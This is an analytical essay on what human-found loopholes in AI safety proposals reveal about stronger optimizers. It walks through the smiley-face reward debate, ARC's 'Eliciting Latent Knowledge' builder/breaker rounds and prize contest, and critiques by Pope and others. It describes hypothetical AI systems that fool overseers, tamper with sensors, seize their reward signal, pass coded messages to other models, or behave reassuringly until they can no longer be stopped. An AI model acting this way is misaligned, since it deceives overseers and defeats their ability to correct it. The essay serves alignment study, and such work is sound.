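# Human-found loopholes in AI safety proposals as evidence about what stronger optimizers will find

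## What a loophole in a safety proposal is, and what people infer from finding one

AI safety researchers propose ways to train, design or oversee AI systems so that the systems do what their designers intend. They test many of these proposals by looking for ways around them, often on paper and before anyone has built a system that could use what they find. One much-discussed case began with *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into far more capable machines as their source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on how to give advanced AI acceptable goals, objected that a powerful enough machine could collect far more of this reward by filling the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces, which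 would make nobody happy. Yudkowsky retells the dispute in *Magical Categories*.

Nobody has run this experiment. The objection came from a person reasoning about a machine that is assumed to reason better than any person. That leaves open what finding a loophole shows about the machine, and what it shows if people search another plan just as hard and find none.

### Proposals, loopholes and purposes

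A *safety proposal* is a plan for training, designing or overseeing an AI system so that it does what its designers intend. It contains some test, such as a reward signal or a human judge's verdict, that is meant to separate good behavior from bad. A *loophole* is an option that passes the test but defeats its purpose. An *exploit* is the use of a loophole by a system or an attacker.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, applies similar distinctions to tax law in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). A typo in the 2017 US tax act classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This was only a bug, since no taxpayer could use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" is a loophole, which companies exploited by moving profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to tax havens. The arrangement follows the rules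 of all the countries involved and counts as a misuse only when compared with what the legislators were trying to achieve.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed over this dependence on purpose. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the story of the molecular faces contradicts itself, because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell the two apart and still count both as smiles. Suppose it learns from photographs, with smiles labeled positive and frowns, cats and boats labeled negative. A rule that counts a molecular smiley as a smile and a rule that excludes it can fit every label equally well. A person rejects the molecular smiley at once because they know what the reward was for, which the labels convey only in part. Yudkowsky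 added that even a perfect smile recognizer would not solve the problem, because the AI could still wire human faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard's reply still has some force. Whether a real recognizer would give a molecular face a high score depends on how that recognizer generalizes, which argument alone cannot settle. The example is weak as a forecast of one particular outcome, but it is much better evidence that the written test fails to match its purpose in some cases.

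Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* puts the general pattern semi-formally. (Arbital was a reference site on which Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) Let U be the score the programmer gives the AI, and V the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer thinks through a set of options N, finds that option *a* has the highest expected score in it, and sees that *a* is also good by V. So it looks like a fine idea to build a machine that maximizes U. But the machine searches a different set, M, which contains *a* and also an option *b* that never occurred to the programmer, with

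E[U | *b*] > E[U | *a*],

while *b* does little for V or actively harms it. Trouble therefore takes two ingredients, a gap between U and V and a search that reaches the place where the gap opens.

The same page describes a real example. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data. He expected this to lead the AI to science and art, since both reveal regularities. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested that the AI could get this gain more easily by building a device that encrypts long, monotonous streams of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. Each stream would look random and resist compression until the key was revealed, then compress to almost nothing. The AI's score would jump without it doing any science or art.

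The machine in this schema is an *optimizer*, a system or process that searches for options that score high on some measure. A training procedure that adjusts a neural network is also an optimizer, and so is a firm of tax accountants. An optimizer's *search strength* is how much of the space of options it can cover and evaluate, given its knowledge, skill, time and access.

### Two inferences, and the bounds they suggest

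People draw two conclusions from human searches for loopholes. When a search finds a loophole, the *inference from a found loophole* is that a stronger optimizer will also find and use it or something like it. When a search finds none, the *inference from a failed search* is that there is probably no loophole that matters.

A loophole that people find in a safety proposal suggests a lower bound on what a stronger system should be able to find. People sometimes also treat a failed search as an upper bound, as though no searcher could find what they could not.

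Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* presents the case for the minimum in its purest form. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to people, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy people can think of. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built to make paperclips will follow plan X, and a critic thinks of plan Y, which should yield more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, then either it will not follow X, or Y has a hidden flaw, or X is better than it looks. The AI will not necessarily choose Y, because it may have a third plan that beats both. The inference includes the words "or something like it" because the critic has established a minimum for how well the AI will do, but not which plan it will choose.

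Efficiency is a demanding assumption. The Arbital page acknowledges that such agents are unknown outside very limited domains, and gives a chess program facing an ordinary player as the closest familiar example. A commenter there pointed out that most arguments about advanced AI concern systems better than people in some ways, and that nothing special happens to the safety problem when a system becomes "better in every way". The inference from a found loophole doesn't require efficiency. It requires a system whose search reaches the loophole and which has some reason to exploit it.

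The maximum has no comparable support, except where people can search everything, as in tic-tac-toe. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) notes that even a perfect machine can only draw at that game against a person who knows the basic strategies. Most of the world is a *rich domain*, a setting too large and irregular for people to search fully, with no known law that rules out the unwanted outcome. In a rich domain, a searcher may win with an option that people would not recognize as a winning one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work, because they would lack the physics. An AI that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they handle badly, and Yudkowsky reads most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way.

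Human searches are also biased. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people asked for ways to produce smiles tend to think of ways they would like, though it presents this as an attempt to psychologize. If it is right, people are worst at finding the options that would do the most damage.

In some domains, known laws can limit what even a stronger optimizer could find. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Few systems of rules are understood that well. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) asks whether AI systems will find ten, a hundred or a thousand undiscovered tax loopholes and answers "We have no idea", even though attorneys and accountants have been searching the tax code for generations.

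The strength of the inference from finding a loophole is independent of the strength of the inference from failing to find one. Suppose people have examined a thousand options, and a stronger system will examine those and a million more. If people found a loophole, the system will find it too, and the only doubt is whether it will use it. If they found nothing, they still know very little about the other million options. In this case, the inference from a found loophole can be sound while the inference from a failed search is weak. The reverse is also possible. If people have searched a game completely, their failure to find a loophole is conclusive, and in other settings an obvious loophole may not be evidence of what a system with no use for it will do.

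In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky describes the underlying asymmetry with a metaphor from logic. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach. One working attack disproves the claim that every attack fails, but any number of failed attacks only make it probable.

### Existence, discovery and use

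People arguing about loopholes often confuse three questions: whether a loophole exists, whether a given system can find it, and whether the system would use it. Hibbard's complaint about the molecular faces was about whether the loophole existed, since it depended on whether the recognizer would really score the faces highly. But he framed it as a point about how intelligent the AI was, which bears on whether the AI could find the loophole.

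For one famous design, the questions are nearly the same. AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the builders would control that channel and so train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the channel from them. AIXI's formal definition already fixes its motives, so it would take any opening it expected to bring more reward.

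Other systems can find a loophole and not use it. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI that seeks smiles. At first it can produce them only by doing its assigned work well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and learns that tickling people makes them smile, so the programmers alter its goal to rule this out. Later, after reading Wikipedia, it realizes that heroin would produce a great deal of what it counts as happiness. Remembering the tickling, it predicts that the programmers would respond by editing its goal again, which would mean less happiness in the long run. It therefore gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until the programmers can no longer stop it. Before then, an observer would see no exploit and might wrongly conclude that the AI had found no loophole or that none existed.

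The story is a fable, and its author calls it oversimplified, but experimenters have begun to study the use of loopholes separately from their discovery. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), deliberately exploiting an ambiguous instruction requires an agent to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction has more than one reading. The experimenters gave language models a goal in their system instructions, such as keeping as many rings as possible, along with a duty to comply with a user whose request was ambiguous. Some models picked the reading that served the system instructions over the one the user meant. Because the experimenters supplied the conflicting goal, the result shows that models can exploit a loophole once they have a reason to, but is weaker evidence of how often such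 reasons arise unprompted. A blind optimizer needs none of these abilities, since a training process that keeps whatever scores well will keep a loophole it happens to find without representing anyone's intentions.

### Where the practice came from

In computer security, the habit of looking for loopholes is called the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled opening a children's ant farm and finding a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, though they need not exploit the flaws they notice. One example is finding a way to follow the letter of a law while getting around its spirit.

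The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, adopted this as a standard for its own field. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* criticizes writers on machine ethics for often asking how a solution will work but seldom how it will fail. Its example is an AI that can only make predictions and give text answers, and that chooses the answer it predicts will lead to the user's stated goal. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is near and certain, and the patient gives up and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

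In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky limits the analogy with computer security. Security presumes an intelligent adversary, and an AI that its designers have built correctly is not one. He still recommends trying to imagine options from the other side without stopping early, and he keeps Schneier's warning that anyone can design a system they cannot break themselves. Quintin Pope rejects even this much in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argues that most fields, including child-rearing, get by without a security mindset, and that a model in training does not face or pose the kind of opposition that a computer network does. This argument counts against stories in which the AI schemes, but less against the molecular faces or the encrypted streams, which require only a search that goes further than the designer's.

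Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* argues for looking ahead rather than building the system and watching, because many of the predicted problems involve an AI that behaves well until its ability passes some threshold, and worse after that. In some of these cases the AI has formed no bad intention beforehand, so even a clear view of its earlier reasoning would not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky had already made this point to Hibbard in May 2003, in a message preserved in Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that the happiness proposal would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people with tiny mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

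Critics in the comments on these pages mostly accepted that foresight is useful but disputed how much effort it deserves. One, writing below *AI safety mindset*, distinguished known problems that would almost certainly make a proposal fail, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive, from those that merely look troubling to a security-minded reader. Working on the second kind leaves less time for the first. Another comment, on the methodology page, objected that many of the foreseen difficulties lacked an explicit model, in that nobody had described a particular level of capability at which a particular gap in understanding leads to catastrophe. Such a description would help show exactly what the problem was and that it was critical. A *hand-built counterexample*, a concrete situation devised by a person in which a proposal would fail, partly meets that demand. Alignment researchers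 later produced these routinely, with a "builder" who makes a proposal and a "breaker" who looks for a case that defeats it.

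## Building counterexamples by hand: eliciting latent knowledge

The fullest example of this method is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is about how to train an AI to tell its overseers things that it knows but they cannot see. The researchers worked on paper, with a "builder" proposing a training method and a "breaker" describing a case in which it would fail. They found such a case for every method they came up with.

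### The vault and the reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building because its many sensors and actuators can be combined in too many ways for a person to manage. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what a camera will show next, given the start of a recording and a possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos by how good they look, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

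People cannot follow most of these sequences. Some stop the thief, but others might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Such a sequence is a loophole because it passes the test while the diamond is gone. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough system might get around any number of sensors, and they thought it dangerous to keep adding them to protect the diamond from its own security system.

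"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors asking the AI. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, a predictor that correctly foresees a diamond on the screen must have represented the tampering somewhere to get the picture right. The report therefore describes attaching a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Getting the reporter to answer honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

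### The rules of the game

The builder starts a round by proposing a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, a world in which the method might fail, and specifies how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the scenario is implausible, either by demanding more detail and looking for contradictions or by showing that training would find the good reporter. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

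This right to object sometimes defeats a counterexample. Before the report, Christiano had told a failure story about an AI that models the world at the level of atoms and reads its predictions off a simulated copy of the computer that stores its data. The story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes itself. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI used a model simpler than the human one but alien to humans, and the same failure came back.

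The breaker must show the reporter giving an unambiguously wrong answer to a question about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must understand the question, for instance because it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words in it. The model must also have the knowledge to answer correctly, which is clearest when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because that is a borderline case of robbery.

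### Four rounds

The breaker has to specify how the predictor reasons before saying anything definite about the reporter. Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people understand the world through a different one. They did not think real neural networks are this tidy, but they saw no reason a method that works for messy predictors should fail for a tidy one.

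The builder first trains the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, and people who can see everything it does answer only the questions they are sure of. The builder hopes the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow. The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

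Let z stand for everything the predictor has worked out about a situation, and v(z) for the part of it that a person gets to see. The translator answers T(z) and the simulator answers H(v(z)). In every training case the people were right, so

T(z) = H(v(z)),

and both reporters get the same score. They come apart only where v(z) would fool a person, which never happens in training. If the people did make a mistake in their labels, the simulator would score better, because it would copy the mistake.

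The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool colleagues who are watching. The operator supplies the labels, since they know which trick they used even when the watchers miss it. This defeats the original simulator, so the breaker improves it. The new simulator does the best inference it can with human concepts, like a watcher who checks for each of a hundred camera flaws a person could think of. It catches the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does, so the training data again give no reason to prefer the translator. But it would miss an attack that depends on physics people do not understand, such as one that corrupts memory through the transistors under conditions that look harmless.

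If the trouble is that people know too little, AI assistants could teach them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes in the builder's favor that the schemes for training trustworthy assistants, such as debate between AI systems, all work. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which a neural network learns, may acquire knowledge that people could not reach through science with the same amount of compute. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more compute to train. This matters because the paper seeks a method that adds little to the compute needed to train an AI, so that developers have no great incentive to risk training without it.

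This seems the weakest of the four counterexamples. A builder could overturn it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that as a fair move but finds no way to show this, because a breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a fact in a particular way.

In the last of these rounds, the builder stops relying on people to discover the better model and instead searches automatically for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them predict best. The breaker replies with *ontology mismatch*: the best model may not contain the concepts people care about. If nothing in it obviously corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", the people who adopt it will predict the camera footage superbly but still be unable to say whether the diamond is there. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*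 compares this to receiving from aliens the code that runs our universe. People might study the code for a few years until they saw how it corresponded to everyday things. But the authors could not describe how people would recognize the right correspondence in whatever model the breaker might choose, so they again had to worry about the human simulator.

### Looking inside the model

These four methods all change the training data, and each still allows a version of the human simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no training strategy that gives feedback on behavior alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against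 their measurements, but they don't measure sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The theorem establishes that the loophole exists for a whole class of proposals, but it leaves open how often such training would yield an honest agent anyway.

It also leaves room for methods that examine how the reporter arrives at its answers. The builder can add a penalty, so that training minimizes

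(error on the training questions) + (penalty on how the reporter works).

Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Penalizing complexity therefore favors the translator, unless the predictor is so large and strange that the dictionary is longer than the model of human thinking. Penalizing computing time meets a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues thought it was much more promising and could not rule out that some clever set of questions would make it work.

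The breaker has to become more inventive as the rounds go on. At one point the builder notices that the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas the simulator needs the finished video, so the builder penalizes reporters that depend on late stages of the prediction. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber rigs the camera, the predictor has not yet computed whether the diamond will disappear, but it has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalized for using later stages will therefore answer that it is safe.

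The later counterexamples also need more assumptions. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features that make the problem hard. The predictor is enormous but has a short description, translating it takes a great deal of computation, simulating a person takes little, and some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever discover. An outsider's proposal had to work in a world with all these features, or show that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. The first counterexample requires only that some situations outside the training data would fool people, and that training might settle on a reporter that those situations also fool. Each added uncertain assumption makes it less likely that all of them hold, so the early human simulator is better evidence about real systems than the late one, even though the late one defeats better proposals.

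### Why a possible failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one consistent case, however unlikely, in which it fails. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also consider this approach efficient because they can test many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

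Christiano had already explained when he would stop looking for counterexamples. He discarded an algorithm if he could tell any plausible story in which it produced an AI that deceived people and resisted correction, or in which it cost too much to compete. If he had a precise algorithm and still could not tell such a story, he thought it was time to build it and see how it worked. He put the chance of getting that far at 25–50%. Even then, he hoped at best for a persuasive case for the algorithm, not a proof of safety, backed by years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible way it could fail. He thought experiments might still turn up failures nobody had anticipated. So a method that consists almost entirely of finding loopholes would, if it succeeded, end by treating the failure to find one as evidence of safety.

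The method depends heavily on what counts as a "plausible" failure story. One reader objected that you can always tell a story in which the designers overlooked some circumstance, the AI learned a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arose. Christiano replied that he would want to know what the AI was thinking and why that led it to do harm. He fills in details until the story contradicts itself or he is fairly convinced that somebody could fill in the rest. The reader did not dispute this but doubted that they could apply the method themselves, because it takes so much intuition. If Christiano one day runs out of failure stories, that will partly reflect what he and a few colleagues find plausible.

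A breaker points out what a plan fails to rule out, without predicting that it will happen. Take *wireheading*, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. According to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, if a plan assumes the AI won't wirehead, a breaker will ask what happens if it does, and will ask the reverse of a plan that assumes it will. The breaker claims only that reward signals cannot rule wireheading out. A commenter on that essay complained that researchers who keep conditioning on speculative dangers end up in a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. In the commenter's view, they give up on ordinary training too early, when they could be finding out which training conditions lead an AI to model its own feedback process. The essay's author replied that a builder is free to make that argument. The rules allow it, but the builder would need facts about training that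 nobody can get with pen and paper.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two situations that people often confuse. When an AI is working against its overseers, one loophole they missed is enough, because the AI will be looking for it. Training is different because gradient descent is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. If it could produce either dangerous or safe models, the risk depends on how common each kind is.

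Both situations occur in the SmartVault. Gradient descent is not especially biased toward the human simulator, so the fact that one could exist is little evidence about how often training would find it. But if training does find it, every plan that would fool a person passes the reporter's check, and the search over actions will pick such a plan whenever it looks better on camera than actually guarding the diamond. A loophole found by hand is therefore much stronger evidence about what the search over actions will find than about what training will find.

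Experiments offer some evidence about the uncertain first step. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained language models to give systematically wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct ones when "Alice" did. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), they then trained a simple linear probe on the models' internal activity in prompts without Bob, and it could recover the correct answer in prompts with Bob. The models therefore still held the right answer internally, in a form that a simple tool could read. This is encouraging for the builder, but the experimenters had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers, which the SmartVault's owners would not know.

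### The prize contest

In January and February 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders. An entry could win $5,000 if it handled every counterexample on the list, forcing the breaker to add something new to the test case. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won the $50,000.

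Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is actually happening, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. ARC's counterexample was a simulator that varies its answers at random, within the range a person would find believable. Others wanted the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI. A bad reporter could then pass information to the second AI in code, through its word choice or made-up answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

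Sam Marks proposed a test based on continuity. Suppose a robber puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine and suddenly safe in the tenth, so the builder could penalize sudden changes in the answers. But this assumes that small changes in the predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the world, and a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could reverse a fact by inserting the word "not".

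Many of these counterexamples follow the same recipe, which the Alignment Research Center had described to entrants in advance. The breaker assumes that the model will do whatever minimizes its training loss, and looks for a way for the model to do that without answering honestly. If simulating a person takes far less computation than translating the predictor's internal state, a simulator with an extra trick for passing the new check usually still takes less.

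The same recipe breaks many proposals, which is some evidence that they share a weakness. The people who design a check can reward only what they can recognize, and a reporter can satisfy the check without being honest. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports this reading for methods that use behavior alone. The support is weaker for methods that look inside the model, because the counterexamples to them often assume that translation is far more demanding than simulation. If that is false of real systems, some of the broken proposals might work. Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and were no longer sure that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty.

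In one family of entries, the model learns from a series of increasingly careful overseers and then has to extrapolate to better ones. One version labels each judgment with the overseer's place in the series. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model may behave badly when given a label that could never have occurred in its training data. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) have since tried a similar idea on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct, with a reward that partly favored agreeing with the user, and told the model each time how suggestible its evaluator was. Then they described a strict evaluator of a kind it had never seen in training. On average the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although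 three of the nine training runs failed to learn the intended behavior. ARC's objection concerns overseers far better than any that people can provide, so an experiment on sums that anyone can check does not settle it. The experiment does show how often the extrapolation worked in a simple case, which a counterexample on paper cannot do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be" among the contest proposals. A handful of families covered about 90% of them, and most explored approaches that ARC had also considered. If the entrants had searched independently, this much overlap would suggest that they had covered most of the ideas people could easily find. But they all worked from the same report and tried to beat the same list of counterexamples, and ARC had told them that it was most interested in methods that look inside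 the model. ARC also decided which proposals it had broken. Some of the convergence must come from the problem itself and some from this shared starting point, but the two are hard to separate because nobody ran a second contest among people who had not seen the report.

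## From a loophole people found to what a stronger system will do

The breakers in ARC's game claimed only that a training method could fail. Someone who predicts that a stronger system will exploit the same loophole claims much more, and needs four premises:

1. *Existence*: the loophole is real.
2. *Coverage*: the stronger system's search reaches it, because that search reaches everything a weaker searcher reached.
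3. *Incentive*: the system's training or goals give it a reason to prefer the loophole to the honest options.
4. *Realism*: the conditions that the counterexample assumes hold in the system that somebody actually builds.

Let p₁ be the probability of existence, p₂ the probability of coverage if the loophole exists, and likewise p₃ and p₄, each assuming the premises before it. Then

P(the system exploits some loophole) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

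The probabilities of the premises multiply, so someone who gives each of the four premises 80% has established a probability of only 41% for the conclusion. The true figure may be higher, because the system may exploit loopholes that nobody has found.

### Existence

Other people can often check a loophole once someone has described it. There are also general reasons to expect loopholes. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on Schneier's blog, argues that nobody can list all the exceptions to a wish. It retells an old joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find any, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

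The essay also contains the main objection, which is that people usually communicate well because a competent listener knows enough context to guess what the speaker meant, or knows to ask. So a gap in the wording of a goal is a loophole only if the test that scores the system has the same gap. A system asked whether there is water in the refrigerator can score by pointing to the water in an eggplant's cells if the test checks only the literal question, but not if a thirsty person does the scoring.

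A stronger system cannot find a loophole that does not exist. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) begins with a puzzle about the number 82,000, whose digits are all 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has found a number above 1 with this property in bases 2 through 6, although people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits long, and nobody has proved that there is none. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that if the number does not exist, creating a superintelligence won't change that. A loophole that people have imagined but not checked may likewise not exist, however strong the system searching for it.

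### Coverage

If the loophole does exist, a stronger search can turn a rare option into a near-certain find. Garrabrant's illustration is a set of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. If p is that chance, the highest of n draws exceeds 4 with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 3% for a thousand draws and 96% for a hundred thousand. For a million it is so close to 100% that the difference hardly matters.

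Strong search also magnifies small errors in the target. If a system picks the number furthest from 0.499 out of ten drawn at random between 0 and 1, its pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, the pick is almost certainly very close to 1, and the same change almost certainly moves it very close to 0. A designer who tests a proposal on a weak system could therefore miss an error that determines what a strong one does.

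In these examples every searcher draws from the same pool, so one that draws more covers more of it. Real searchers also differ in where they look. Pope noted in 2023 that GPT-4 outscored most people on many difficult exams but still could not reliably count the words in a sentence. Go programs stronger than any human player have lost to simple strategies that exploited gaps in what they had learned. In both cases a system that was stronger by a broad measure failed at something people could do.

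A capable system may also choose not to search every possible plan. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent can think about what to think about next, and so leave whole regions of plans unexamined. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that considering only two or three plans does not in itself make an agent safe. He said those plans are presumably not random, and safety depends on how the agent came up with them.

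In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does, training can reinforce only behavior that the model tries, so a loophole it never stumbles on brings no reward. But a model that learns from human writing may already know a published loophole without having to search for it. A stronger system is more likely to find a loophole that people found, but a forecaster still has to ask whether the particular system would reach that particular loophole.

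### Incentive

A system can know about a loophole and have no reason to exploit it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, considers safety plans in which a helper model is used to train or check a more powerful one. The powerful system is more likely to exploit the helper's flaws if it is trained to optimize the helper's output or is aware of its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with that output.

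Pope objects to security thinking mostly because it assumes this incentive. In computer security, a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent does not change to defeat the technique. In Pope's phrase, the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". A trained system also does not necessarily pursue what its training measured. Language models predict text well, but Pope sees no sign that they try to make text easier to predict. Similarly, water settles at the lowest point it can reach, but it does not dig out lakebeds to get lower.

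Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The philanthropist suggests that security is hard because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer. The professional replies that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but a process that selects for misbehavior might. Garrabrant says explicitly that his argument covers any optimization, adversarial or not.

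Pope and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different searches. Suppose a technique gives an AI good values in 99 training runs out of 100. If nothing is searching for the bad run, the risk stays at 1%. Now suppose that a safety check stops 99 harmful plans out of 100, and that an AI considers a thousand harmful plans while looking for the highest score. If the check's mistakes are independent, at least one of these plans gets through with probability

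1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%,

and the AI will choose it if it outscores the honest plans. Developers could expose themselves to the same effect in training, by producing many models and keeping whichever does best on a test that a bad model can ace.

A commenter on Pope's essay argued that developers need security thinking when they choose a training objective and data. Training may be neutral, the commenter said, but it searches for a program that does well on whatever they chose, and some choices will produce an AI that reasons against its developers. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denied that the possibility of creating one makes today's training adversarial. He also thought that researchers had made enormous progress in getting models not to game their specifications, mostly by first training them on large amounts of text, which makes them generalize more sensibly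 from a few examples.

People also dispute whether experience from security applies to machine learning at all. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues that it does, because a system has only the security features its designers deliberately put in. Pope replies that machine learning tolerates changes that older fields do not. Engineers can double a model's size or swap neighboring layers with little harm, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks would make it explode. Another commenter objected that this confuses power with aim, because doubling a number in a rocket's navigation will also make it miss the moon.

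The two camps draw opposite conclusions from how new the field is. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the security professional says that a careful programmer can perhaps protect a simple system by looking up the usual methods, but that a system so new that its builders must invent their own methods is "serious business". Pope takes novelty as a reason to distrust intuitions from every older field, including security. Pope's examples show that neural networks are less brittle than ordinary software, but not what happens when something searches for the inputs on which a network fails.

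### Caring about the grade or the work

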